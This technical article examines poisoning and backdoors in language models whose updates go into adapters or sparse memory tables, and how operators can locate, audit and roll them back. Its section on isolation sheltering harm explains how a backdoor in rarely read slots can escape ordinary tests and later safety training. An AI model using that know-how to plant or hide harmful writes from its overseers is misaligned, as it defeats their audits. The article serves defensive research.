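# Finding, Auditing and Undoing Harmful Updates in Isolated Model Memory

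## How isolated updates can shelter harm and expose it

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually stop adjusting them before release. Researchers working on continual learning try to let a released model keep learning, for instance from new documents, users' corrections or its own mistakes. A *write* is any change that learning makes to stored parameters.

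A *harmful write* makes the model behave in a way its operator would reject, whether an attacker planted it or the model picked it up by accident. It can be as small as one wrong fact. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a model that, after further training on poisoned text, named Marseille as the capital of France, and continued to do so even when its replies had degraded into chatter about a long weekend. A harmful write can also change the model's conduct. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), a safety-trained Llama 2 model learned maths word problems from data that was one-tenth harmful, and afterwards attacks meant to draw harmful answers from it succeeded 76.7% of the time.

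Suppose the operator of such a model hears of the fault some weeks later. The operator has to find out how far it goes and remove it, preferably without throwing away everything else the model has learned in those weeks. How hard that is depends partly on where the write went. Training may spread it through the whole model, or confine it to a separate part such as an adapter or a memory table. Confinement may help a harmful write survive later training. It may also make the write easier to find, inspect and delete. (Assistants that keep text notes outside their weights raise a different problem, since anyone with access can open the notes and read them.)

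### Three places to store an update

*Dense weights* are the parameters a model uses on every input, chiefly those of its attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would alter the error on the training examples. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Learning one new fact therefore makes millions of tiny changes to weights that the model also uses for grammar and arithmetic.

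An *adapter* is a small set of added matrices that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and the chosen rank is 16, A reduces the input to 16 numbers and B expands them into a change to the output. The change is called "low rank" because it can move the output in at most 16 independent directions. A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, against about 4.2 million in W. The operator can keep them in a separate file and detach them, but they act on every input while they are attached.

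A *memory slot* is one row of a large learned table inside the model, and the model reads it only when an input selects it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a memory layer in which each of N slots has a key and a value, both of them vectors that training can adjust. From an input x the model computes a query q(x), scores every key against it, and keeps the k best:

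$$I = \mathrm{TopK}(K\,q(x),\,k), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

Here K is the matrix of all keys, and K_I contains the k highest-scoring keys. The softmax turns their scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so y is a weighted average of the k retrieved values. The layer then rescales y according to the input and passes it on. Lin and colleagues used a table with a million slots. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the layer read 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups.

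Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, replaced the comparison with keys by a hash, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns an input into an arbitrary-looking row number and always gives the same number for the same input. Their design is called Engram. At each position the model takes the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to a set length, and runs each of these short sequences (n-grams) through several hash functions, each with its own table. It joins the retrieved rows into one vector e. Since two unrelated n-grams may land on the same row, and since a phrase may mean different things in different places, the model also computes a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the retrieved rows count:

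$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{contribution} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

In this formula, h is the model's internal state at that position, a vector of d numbers, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rows fit the context poorly, the gate falls towards zero. The matrices W_K and W_V, and a short smoothing step that follows, are *fusion parameters*, shared weights that everything from the table must pass through.

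To audit a memory with learned keys, the operator has to run the model to see which slots a sentence reads, because the choice of slots depends on the model's internal state. The operator can compute the row numbers for an Engram table in advance, since they depend only on the text.

Released models already contain tables of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion in Engram memory. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adds 51 billion parameters of n-gram tables to a model of 125 billion. The tables have about 770 million and 320 million rows respectively, based on the row sizes that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) list in *Let the Gate Decide*. When Chen and colleagues set the DeepSeek model's tables to zero, it lost 36.8 points on PopQA, a quiz about obscure people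 and things, which was more than two thirds of its score. Other models may depend less on their tables. In the two Metis-1.6 models that *Think Twice* (2026) covers, training almost closed the gates and removing the memory barely affected performance, so a bad value in one of those slots would probably have little effect.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Isolating updates was originally meant to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, not to improve security. A neural network that trains on new material often loses abilities it had before, because old and new abilities share weights. If the same weights serve both medicine and general knowledge, a training step that improves the medical answers also changes weights that the general answers depend on, and nothing in the new data restores them. Developers can mix old training data into the new, but the amount of old data they need grows as the model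 learns more.

Slots reduce the sharing. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical exam questions in three ways. They then measured how its general knowledge (TriviaQA) and its prediction of ordinary text (perplexity, where lower is better) had changed.

| Training method | Numbers updated per step | Medical exam accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Perplexity |
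|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory slots | about 1.4 million | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | about 9 million | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 494 million | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The slot method caused almost no forgetting, but the model also learned about half as much as with the other two methods, which may partly explain the result. Lin and colleagues' comparison controls for this better. At equal levels of new learning, performance on an older question set fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with slots. Gupta and colleagues also caution that they did not separate the effect of local updates from that of the earlier training that installed the memory layers.

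### The case that isolation shelters harm

Isolation keeps later training from overwriting harmful facts as well as useful ones. If no example in the later training data reads a slot, the gradient for that slot is exactly zero, so the slot doesn't change. Sparse memory finetuning also freezes most of the slots that the new data does read. An operator who responds to a fault with more safety training may therefore never change the slot that causes it.

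The greatest worry is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as a rare condition tied to an adversarial action, with normal behaviour everywhere else. An Engram table already has that structure, because a nonsense phrase hashes to its own set of rows and the model would not normally read the whole set when processing ordinary text. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *BADENGRAM* that an attacker can confine a working backdoor to the memory part of a model.

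Ordinary tests are also likely to miss such a slot, but a rarely read slot can still have a strong effect when it is read. Chen and colleagues recorded the gates of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" At the word "The", the model read rows that had come up about half a million times in a reference text of 115 million tokens, and the gate was 0.035. At the pieces of "Pianoplayers", it read rows that had come up at most 15 times, and the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26. The pattern held over 4,000 questions. In lookups by token pairs at the earlier of the model's two memory layers, rows that never occurred in the reference text accounted for 14% of the reads but 23% of the weight, a measure that combines the gate with the size of the row. Rows with more than a thousand occurrences accounted for 32% of the reads but 3.8% of the weight. These rows were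 all legitimate, but almost no test would read a harmful value stored under a rare name, and when a user's question finally did, the gate would tend to let it through.

A test on unrelated facts can miss harmful updates even when they are not confined to slots. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) fed small models a stream of true and false claims and stored what they learned in a LoRA adapter, which acts on every input. After each batch, one of the paper's safeguards checked 200 unrelated facts and undid the batch if the model's answers about them had got worse. This slowed learning and did not keep the lies out, because a lie about one thing hardly affects the model's answers about anything else.

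A slot may not be a perfect shelter. Hash collisions make frequent and rare n-grams share rows, as *Think Twice* reports of its own tables, so later training on common text can overwrite part of a rare phrase's memory by chance, though a phrase seldom loses all of its rows when there are several hash functions. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters slightly at every step, can weaken an unused slot. If later training changes the fusion parameters, an untouched row may have a different effect.

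No published study appears to have directly measured how long harmful slot writes survive later training. Fogel and colleagues call their backdoor persistent, but in their main experiments they evaluate the attacked model as saved, without training it further. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It changed facts in an n-gram table and found that the new answers held up through 5,000 successive edits. The new facts came from a benchmark of invented falsehoods, so in a narrow sense these were false writes that lasted. However, the later writes all came from the same editing method, which deliberately avoids large changes to heavily shared slots, whereas ordinary retraining does not.

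There is more evidence about adapters. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used LoRA to add triggered behaviours to models and then fine-tuned the models again. The behaviours often survived when the new data consisted of general instructions, and sometimes weakened when it consisted of code. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that later fine-tuning may erase a backdoor, preserve it, partly degrade it, or leave the trigger working while the action changes. Neither result can be assumed to hold for slots without a test. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studied models that write to their own weights as they read. Four of 24 passages caused most of the serious damage, but the experiment reset the model between comparisons, so it did not measure recovery. *MemoryDojo* (2026) made the missing measurement for text notes, following planted notes through agents'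 later tasks. The agents retrieved them in 33% to more than 80% of those tasks, depending on the memory system.

The mechanism behind the shelter argument is sound, but nobody yet knows how much longer a harmful write lasts in a slot than in dense weights. An operator would still be unwise to count on later training to remove it.

### The case that isolation helps the defender

The defender's argument starts from the same sparsity, since a write to a slot has an address. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) stored single facts in small Engram models by changing about 16 rows for each fact, and left every other parameter bit-identical. Given a suspicious phrase, an operator can compute which rows it reads and inspect only those. Li contrasts this with LoRA, where an update has no address because training the model to make one answer likelier also changes directions that unrelated text uses.

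Subtracting the old table from the new one also shows exactly which rows the write changed and by how much. The same subtraction works on dense weights, but full fine-tuning changes nearly every parameter. A *write log* records which parameters changed, when, by how much and because of which data, so it is much smaller when a write changes only a few rows. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a training step changed at most 1,536 slots. At two bytes a number, saving their old contents takes about 3 megabytes of storage, compared with about a gigabyte for each step of full fine-tuning.

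The write can then be undone by copying the old rows back. For each request, Li's server saves the original rows, writes in the requesting user's facts, runs the model and restores the originals. Cai and colleagues offer evidence that a single update can be picked out even among thousands. When they switched off only the slot changes belonging to one edited fact, the model largely stopped giving the edited answer, while switching off an equal number of randomly chosen changes made no difference.

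An address is useful to an operator who already knows the trigger, or who kept a log or a clean copy of the table. Someone who downloads a model with 320 million rows and has none of these has no obvious place to begin. Each row is an unlabeled list of a few hundred numbers, so opening one does not reveal what it stores. Different edits also often need the same n-gram rows, an overlap that Cai and colleagues built their method around, so restoring an old row may remove a good update along with the bad one.

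### Noticing, locating, understanding, rolling back

"Finding and fixing" a harmful write covers four separate tasks, and isolation helps with them very unequally.

*Noticing* that something is wrong usually begins with the model's behaviour, when a user complains or a monitor catches a bad answer. Isolation helps little here, and it makes noticing harder if ordinary tests seldom read the slot. Comparing files can reveal tampering in a table that should never change, but in a model that keeps learning, the table changes all the time, so a difference by itself is no reason for concern.

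*Locating* means finding the parameters responsible, and isolation could help most with this task. Locating also includes tracing those parameters back to the training examples that changed them, which requires a log.

*Understanding* means establishing which inputs a located write acts on, what it makes the model produce, and whether that is harmful. Metales and Grabenheinrich's results show why knowing a write's exact location is not enough to determine whether it is harmful. They scored each incoming claim by how strongly the original model's own answer contradicted it. The score separated lies about familiar facts from true new facts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the same lies were compared with legitimate updates of familiar facts, the AUC was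 0.53. A correction and a lie both overwrite something the model had learned, and they differ in whether they match the outside world.

*Rolling back* a write means removing its effects. *Full rollback* returns the model to an earlier saved version and loses everything learned since. *Selective rollback* removes one write and its effects while keeping the other things the model has learned. Anyone who saved a checkpoint (a complete copy of the parameters at some moment) can do a full rollback, whatever kind of storage the model uses. An operator with dense weights and a good checkpoint can remove a harmful write perfectly without knowing which weights it changed, as long as they know it came after the checkpoint. Any fair test has to account for this, which leaves isolated memory a possible advantage only in locating the write and in selective rollback.

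That advantage can be considerable, because full rollback discards useful learning along with the harm when the two arrive together. One of the learners in Metales and Grabenheinrich's study restored its previous snapshot whenever a check on old facts showed too much damage. In a stream where half of the new material was lies, it discarded 94 of 100 batches, including the true claims in them.

Selective rollback from dense weights looks easy on paper. After n writes the parameters are

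$$\theta_n = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n$$

and an operator with a log can subtract the harmful Δ_j. The trouble is that training computed every later Δ on a model that already contained Δ_j. Those later writes may lean on it or compensate for it, so the result of the subtraction is in general a model that no course of training would have produced. With slots there is a case in which the subtraction is exact. If the harmful write changed only certain slots, and none of the later training data read those slots, then every later gradient was the same as it would have been without the harmful write. Putting back the old rows gives precisely the model that would exist if the write had never happened.

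If nothing else reads a memory slot, later training leaves a harmful update there untouched, but an operator can also remove the update cleanly. A designer cannot have much of one effect without the other. Real cases will often not meet this condition, because later examples read the slot, two edits share a row, or the write also changed the fusion parameters. The operator then has to test whether selective rollback worked, checking both that the harmful behaviour is gone under every phrasing that used to produce it and that the other updates still work.

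## Slot access counts in Meta's sparse memory finetuning

An operator can undo a slot write exactly if no later training example read the slots it changed. Checking this requires *access counts*, which record how often the model reads each slot while processing a given set of text. Sparse memory finetuning, a training method from Meta, already collects these counts at every step. Lin and colleagues use them to choose which slots to change, not to investigate changes afterwards. *STAPLE* (2026), a paper on adding memory tables to finished models, likewise describes work on this method as being about acquiring and retaining knowledge. The idea that the counts could be used in an audit is therefore an inference from how the method works, and no one seems to have published an experiment testing it.

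### Choosing the slots to change

Lin and colleagues began with a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, in which a memory table replaces the feed-forward part of layer 12. Each of the table's million slots holds 1,024 numbers. The model had this table throughout its original training, so the slots held general knowledge before the experiment started.

Each token requires 32 reads in each of four parallel lookups, or 128 in total, so a batch of 64 sequences of 64 tokens each requires 64 × 64 × 128 = 524,288 reads. Some of the slots read are specific to the fact the batch teaches. Others help with grammar or the broad subject, and changing them would damage unrelated abilities. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch read, the model learned the new facts about as well but forgot more of the old ones.

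To tell the two kinds of slot apart, they borrowed TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from document search. A word scores highly under TF-IDF if it is frequent in one document and absent from most others. Here slots take the place of words, and batches take the place of documents:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{|\{b \in B : c_b(i) > 0\}|+1}$$

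The first factor is slot i's share of all reads in the current batch. In the second, B is a fixed set of background batches, and c_b(i) is the number of times batch b reads slot i. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of general web text for B. The method updates the values of the t highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. Frozen slots still contribute to the model's output.

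Suppose the current batch reads one slot 500 times, and only 2 of the 1,000 background batches read it at all. The batch reads another slot 5,000 times, but so do 990 of the background batches at least once. With natural logarithms, the scores are

$$\frac{500}{524{,}288}\ln\frac{1001}{3} \approx 0.00554, \qquad \frac{5000}{524{,}288}\ln\frac{1001}{991} \approx 0.000096$$

The specialised slot scores about 58 times higher, although the model read it a tenth as often. A slot that the model reads in every background batch scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

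In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 facts from the TriviaQA quiz, one after another. Each batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact, and t was 500. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate question set, using F1, a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. This score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with the slot method. In another experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and t was raised to 10,000 because a passage contains more information than a single fact. The slot method again matched the other two on the new material and caused much less forgetting.

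Differences in optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, complicate the comparison a little. Full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients, while the slot method used SGD, which in its plain form keeps none. But the slot method also forgot less when all three used AdamW, and full fine-tuning still forgot heavily with SGD. At the learning rate where it learned most, full fine-tuning with SGD reached an F1 of 0.65 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01, compared with 0.14 at settings too weak for it to learn anything.

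The choice of background text also mattered. When Lin and colleagues counted background reads on TriviaQA itself instead of web text, forgetting rose significantly because the ranking no longer protected the slots the model relies on for general text. An auditor would also have to choose a background text, since a slot is rare only relative to a particular body of text.

### Replications on a smaller model

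Two papers from the same group at the University of Michigan repeated the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model with no memory layers of its own. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues replaced the feed-forward parts of three layers with new memory tables, trained the tables on general instructions to repair the damage this caused, and then taught the model new facts. The slot method learned the facts within a few hundred steps. Full fine-tuning learned less in that time and consistently made the model worse at school maths problems. Gupta and colleagues later found that replacing the original parts raised perplexity by about 26% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and that adding the memory beside those parts avoided most of this damage.

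Both papers also tried another rule for choosing slots, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If p is a slot's share of the reads in the current batch and q is its share in the background, the rule scores the slot as

$$\text{score}_{KL}(i) = p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

Adding a tiny constant avoids dividing by zero. Goyal and colleagues calculated q from the number of background batches that read the slot, so a slot that every batch reads once counts as just as common as one that every batch reads a thousand times. Gupta and colleagues used the total number of background reads instead, so that p and q measure the same thing.

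The KL rule can reverse the ranking that TF-IDF gives. Suppose that, of roughly 524 million background reads, the specialised slot in the example above accounts for 1,000 and the busy one for a million. The current batch reads the busy slot about five times more than usual. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the busy slot scores about 2.6 times higher than the specialised one, because the rule multiplies the surprise by the slot's share of reads. TF-IDF ranks the busy slot lower because the only background information it uses is that nearly every batch reads that slot.

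This fits Gupta and colleagues' suspicion, based on their results, that KL keeps updating the same heavily read slots, some of which may also hold older facts. In their main design, KL learned more, reaching 36.9% on the medical exam compared with 34.6% for TF-IDF. Across their designs, KL tended to protect the prediction of ordinary text, while TF-IDF tended to protect TriviaQA answers. Goyal and colleagues also had mixed results. TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better when the new facts came from TriviaQA, but KL was steadier when they came from SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

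The size of the table matters more to an auditor than the selection rule. Gupta and colleagues trained for three passes over 60,000 questions in batches of 16, which is 11,250 steps. Each step selected up to 1,536 of the 49,152 slots, so the average slot may have been selected about 350 times. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 steps with 500 slots each would make half a million slot updates in a table of a million slots. A harmful write in this larger table has a fair chance of being the last to change many of its slots, while in the smaller table hundreds of later updates would have changed the same slots.

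### How many slots hold one fact

Lin and colleagues examined where individual facts were stored. For each fact, they identified a *core set* of slots, typically 100 to 500, that the model read both in every training paraphrase and when it answered the question. They also looked for the smallest t that still let the model learn the answer.

| Fact | Slots in the core set | Smallest t that was enough |
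|---|---|---|
| Length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The slots that TF-IDF selected tended to coincide with the core set, often at the edges of names, although the selection procedure had no access to the test question. This is encouraging for an auditor, who usually starts from a bad answer and wants to find the slots behind it. But the evidence is thin, because Lin and colleagues judged the match by looking at shaded examples and did not report how often it held across all 1,000 facts.

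Updating 25 slots (t = 25) was enough to teach the model the name of the cat. But if a run had updated 500 slots, restoring 25 of them might not make the model forget the name, because the other 475 might be enough to produce the answer.

### From a bad answer to the training step

Suppose a model built this way tells users that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The operator could write a dozen paraphrases of the false claim and the questions that prompt it, run the model on them, and list the slots it reads every time. Ranking these slots by TF-IDF would put those used for all kinds of text at the bottom. The operator could then search the write log for training steps that changed many of the highest-ranked slots, and read the data used in those steps.

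In a large table, such a match would stand out. If the core set has 300 slots and an unrelated step changed 500 random slots out of a million, the expected overlap is 0.15 of a slot. Real writes are not random, and facts about other medicines would overlap more, but a step that changed several dozen of the 300 would be worth inspecting. In one of the 16,384-slot tables that Gupta and colleagues used, a step that changed 512 random slots would change about nine of the 300 by chance.

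Lin and colleagues' design would also let the operator reconstruct missing records. Unlike addresses in an Engram table, the slots that a text reads depend on the model's internal state. But the layers below the memory, which produce that state, stay frozen, as do the keys and the calculation of the query. Updates therefore don't change which slots a text reads, and a given batch always selects the same 500. An operator who kept the training batches could rerun a suspicious one to see which slots it changed, even without a write log. In the Qwen replications, this holds only for the lowest of the three memory layers, because changed values there alter the input to the layers above.

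Before restoring a slot, the operator could also use access counts to check how often recent user requests read it. If almost no requests read it except those about the medicine, restoring it is unlikely to affect much else.

### The size of a write log

At two bytes per number, the old contents of 500 slots take 500 × 1,024 × 2 = 1,024,000 bytes, or about 1 MB per step. The slot numbers add about 2 kilobytes. A log of 1,000 such steps would take about 1 GB, half the size of one copy of the table. With 10,000 slots per step, as in the Wikipedia experiment, each log entry would take about 20 MB. At one step per passage, the log for 1,824 passages would take about 37 GB. Logging full fine-tuning of the same model would take about 2.6 GB per step, or 2.6 terabytes for 1,000 steps. Developers of ordinary models usually save a complete copy only occasionally, for crash recovery and experiments.

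Recording a slot's old contents is safer than recording how much it changed. Computers round their results, so adding a small change and then subtracting it may not give back the original number. The operator can still work out the change by comparing successive saved versions of the slot.

For an exact rollback, the log must also record which slots each batch read. A later batch may read a harmful slot without changing it, because the slot was not among its top 500. The harmful value still affects the model's output on that batch, and therefore the gradients for the slots that the batch does change. Recording one bit for each of a million slots takes only 125 kilobytes per step.

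### Restoring, subtracting and replaying

Suppose that step j of n made the harmful write. Using θ for the parameters and Δ for the change made by a step, the operator has three ways to undo it:

$$\text{restore: } \theta_{j-1} \qquad \text{subtract: } \theta_n - \Delta_j \qquad \text{replay: } \theta_{j-1} + \Delta'_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta'_n$$

Restoring fully rolls the model back to the snapshot from before the harmful step. Subtracting removes the logged change from the current model. Replaying starts from the snapshot, skips the harmful step and reruns the later ones, computing new changes (Δ′).

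Restoring, replaying and subtracting can give three different answers even for a single number. Suppose the number starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to its example's target. A harmful example with a target of 10 moves it to 5, then a legitimate example with a target of 2 moves it to 3.5. Restoring the starting value gives 0, which loses the legitimate update. Replaying only the legitimate example gives 1. Subtracting the harmful change gives 3.5 − 5 = −1.5, because the legitimate step had lowered the number by 1.5 to correct for the harmful write, and that correction remains after the write is removed.

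*Unrolling SGD* (2021) works out this leftover for neural networks in general. Applied to a logged change, its expansion gives, to a first approximation,

$$\theta_{\text{subtract}} - \theta_{\text{replay}} \approx \eta^2 \sum_{i>j} H_i\, g_j$$

where η is the learning rate, g_j is the gradient of the harmful step, and H_i (the Hessian) describes how the gradient at step i responds to small changes in the parameters. In the example, η is 0.5, H is 1 and g is −10, so the formula gives −2.5, exactly the distance from 1 to −1.5. In tests on image classifiers, the paper's estimate of the error for a related method of removal rose almost in proportion to the number of training steps. Computing the missing terms instead of leaving them out can cost about as much as training again.

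With slots, a term in the sum is zero whenever batch i reads none of the slots that the harmful step changed. Suppose each of the 500 changed slots appears in 2 of every 1,000 later batches, as the specialised slot did in the background text. A later batch would then read one of the 500 on average. The reads probably cluster in batches on the same subject, so many batches would read none. Over hundreds of further steps, however, at least one batch will almost certainly read a changed slot. Exact subtraction may therefore be uncommon even with rare slots, although the error would often be small.

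Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed subtraction as a way to delete personal data. They logged the parameter changes from each training batch and later subtracted the changes made by batches that contained the data. They noted that the resulting model differs from one trained without those batches. On an image classifier, an attack that tries to recognise training examples identified 97% of the targeted ones before the subtraction and none afterwards. The classifier's overall accuracy stayed close to its old level when they removed 1% of the batches or fewer, and fell quickly beyond that, though a little more training usually repaired it.

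Passing such a test does not show that the parameters are close to those of a clean model. *Unrolling SGD* applied the Graves method to 27 image models and compared each with a model retrained without the deleted example. The distance between the two models' parameters had no consistent relation to a standard score for how recognisable the example still was. This distance may matter more to an operator who plans to keep training the repaired model than to one who only needs to stop a false answer.

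An operator without a log can still subtract a harmful update if an old checkpoint and the harmful data survive. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the old checkpoint on the data to be removed, measure how its parameters change, and subtract a scaled version of that change from the current model. In one test, they check whether a model trained on documents with false claims about well-known people and things recovers its earlier knowledge. The method often did better than existing ones, and remained useful when the checkpoint was hundreds of billions of training tokens older than the harmful data. It only estimates the harmful change, so an operator with a proper log needs it less.

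Replay avoids the leftover but requires rerunning training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) reran training without chosen examples. The resulting parameters and optimizer state matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run that gave the examples zero weight. This worked for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Because replay recomputes the changes, its log only needs to record the order of the data, the random seeds, the learning rates and the step boundaries. For the largest model, the log took 4.1 MB, compared with 11 GB for one checkpoint.

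The training had to run on a single GPU with fixed software, and the developer had to start the log before training began. Replay also saves little computation when the bad examples are scattered. A single example at a random point means rerunning half of the training on average, and 20 scattered examples mean rerunning about 95% of it. (Retraining only the affected shard of the data is cheaper, but the developer must have split the model's training into shards from the start.)

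Sparse slots might reduce the computation needed for replay. The operator would list the slots that the harmful step changed, then go through the later steps in order. If a step's batch read no listed slots, its logged changes would still be correct, and the operator could copy them. If it read a listed slot, the operator would recompute the step and add the slots it changed to the list. With an optimizer that stores no information about past gradients, this should give the same result as a full replay. The amount of computation saved depends on how fast the list grows, which nobody has measured.

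### What momentum adds

Many optimizers carry over movement from earlier steps. With ordinary momentum, each step keeps 90% of the previous movement and adds the new gradient to it. A slot that receives only one gradient, a harmful g, first moves by ηg, then by 0.9ηg, then by 0.81ηg, and so on to a total of 10ηg. The log entry for the harmful step records only the first ηg, a tenth of the total. If the operator subtracts that entry after the movement has died away, nine tenths of the harmful write remain. If the operator restores the slot's old contents before then, the leftover momentum pushes the slot in the harmful direction again.

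The operator therefore has to restore the optimizer state along with the slot. Abdullah X includes this in the definition of exact deletion because two models with equal parameters but different optimizer states will learn differently from then on. AdamW stores two extra numbers for each parameter, so a complete entry would be at least three times as large.

AdamW can also change slots that are supposed to stay frozen. The Qwen replications freeze a slot by setting its gradient to zero, and Gupta and colleagues trained with AdamW. Standard AdamW still moves a parameter whose gradient is zero if momentum remains from an earlier step, and weight decay shrinks it as well. Unless the code skips the frozen rows, a step may change more than the 1,536 rows it selects. Comparing the table before and after each step would give a more reliable log than the list of selected slots. Lin and colleagues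 switched to SGD because it reduced forgetting, after noticing that AdamW's features can interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways. Plain SGD would also make their updates much easier to undo.

### Limits of access counts as evidence

In a table trained with TF-IDF, searching for changed slots that ordinary text seldom reads won't help find harmful writes, because the rule sends every write to such slots. If the model has learned 1,000 facts and one of them is false, the slots behind the false one look no different from the rest. A change to a slot that nearly all background batches read is more informative. TF-IDF would hardly ever choose such a slot, so the change suggests a bug or someone editing the table by hand. The KL rule sometimes selects busy slots in normal operation, so the same change is ambiguous in a table trained with that rule.

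The counts also describe whole batches. Lin and colleagues put one fact in each batch, so an auditor could trace a log entry from their experiment to one fact. A batch in Gupta and colleagues' experiment held 16 different exam questions. If one of these were poisoned, the other 15 would largely determine which rows the step selected, and the poisoned question would alter whichever of those rows it also read. An auditor could not tell from the log which of the 16 was responsible. If the operator still had the questions and a copy of the model from that step, they could run the questions one at a time to separate their reads and gradients. Grouping training data by source would make later tracing easier. Lin and colleagues suggest ranking slots by sequence instead of by batch as a possible refinement of their method, which would also help an auditor.

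Each read adds one to the count however little the slot contributes. The softmax might give one slot a weight of 0.001 on each of 500 reads, for a total of 0.5, and another a weight of 0.3 on each of 10 reads, for a total of 3. The slot with the lower count has six times the total weight. Adding up weights instead of reads, and allowing for the size of the stored values, would give a better ranking, but it would still show only which slots are active during the bad answer, not which ones cause it. To find the cause, the operator has to restore the suspected slots, ask the question again, and compare the result with that of restoring an equal number of other recently changed slots. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the two replications report such a test.

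That test should include wordings that the operator did not use to find the slots. The model reads partly different slots for different paraphrases of a fact, so a repair based on a dozen wordings could leave the false answer intact for others.

All three studies taught the models facts or exam answers. A write that changed a model's general conduct, for example by making it more likely to help with attacks, would have to work across many kinds of input, and TF-IDF steers training away from the slots those inputs share. Such a write might fail to take hold, or it might spread over thousands of rare slots and be much harder to collect than a single fact such as a cat's name.

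## Per-user Engram tables and exact removal

In an Engram table, unlike in Meta's method, the wording of a text alone determines which rows the model reads. Li used that property to give an assistant personal memory, which holds facts about one user, such as a doctor's name or an allergy, that the model should recall only for that user. Li's goals were privacy and low storage use, not security, but the design is also the strongest argument for isolation because an operator can compute where a write went and remove it completely.

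No Engram weights were public when Li began, so Li trained four small models with between 178 million and 1.22 billion parameters. Each has a 51-million-parameter memory split between two layers. The models were trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions, and the main tests used synthetic facts made from sentence templates.

### Writing a fact and taking it out

If the fact to store is that a user's doctor is Dr. Patel, the trigger is the harmless wording just before the answer, such as "My doctor's name is Dr." The model hashes the last two tokens of that phrase with eight functions and the last three with eight more, which gives about 16 rows. Li then searches for values for those rows that make "Patel" the most likely next token.

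The quickest way is to solve for them directly. Leaving the gate aside, the joined rows e add W_V e to the model's internal state, and the model scores each possible next token by comparing its state with that token's *output vector*, u. So Li solves for rows whose contribution points towards the answer:

$$e = W_V^{+}\,u_{\text{answer}}$$

Here W_V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_V, the nearest thing to dividing by that matrix. This closed-form solution takes less than a millisecond to compute, and about 15 steps of gradient descent improve it. For users with more than about 30 facts, Li recommends joint optimization, which trains all of a user's rows together so they interfere less with one another.

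The server keeps each user's rows in an *override map*, a small dictionary that pairs row numbers with values. For each request, it swaps that user's values into the table, runs the model and restores the saved original rows.

To remove a fact for good, the operator deletes its entries from the map. Deleting the whole map restores the user's original model, bit for bit. This meets the strict standard in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), which counts deletion as exact if it produces the same model as retraining without the deleted data. Nothing else in Li's system learns from a user's facts, so no trace of them remains elsewhere.

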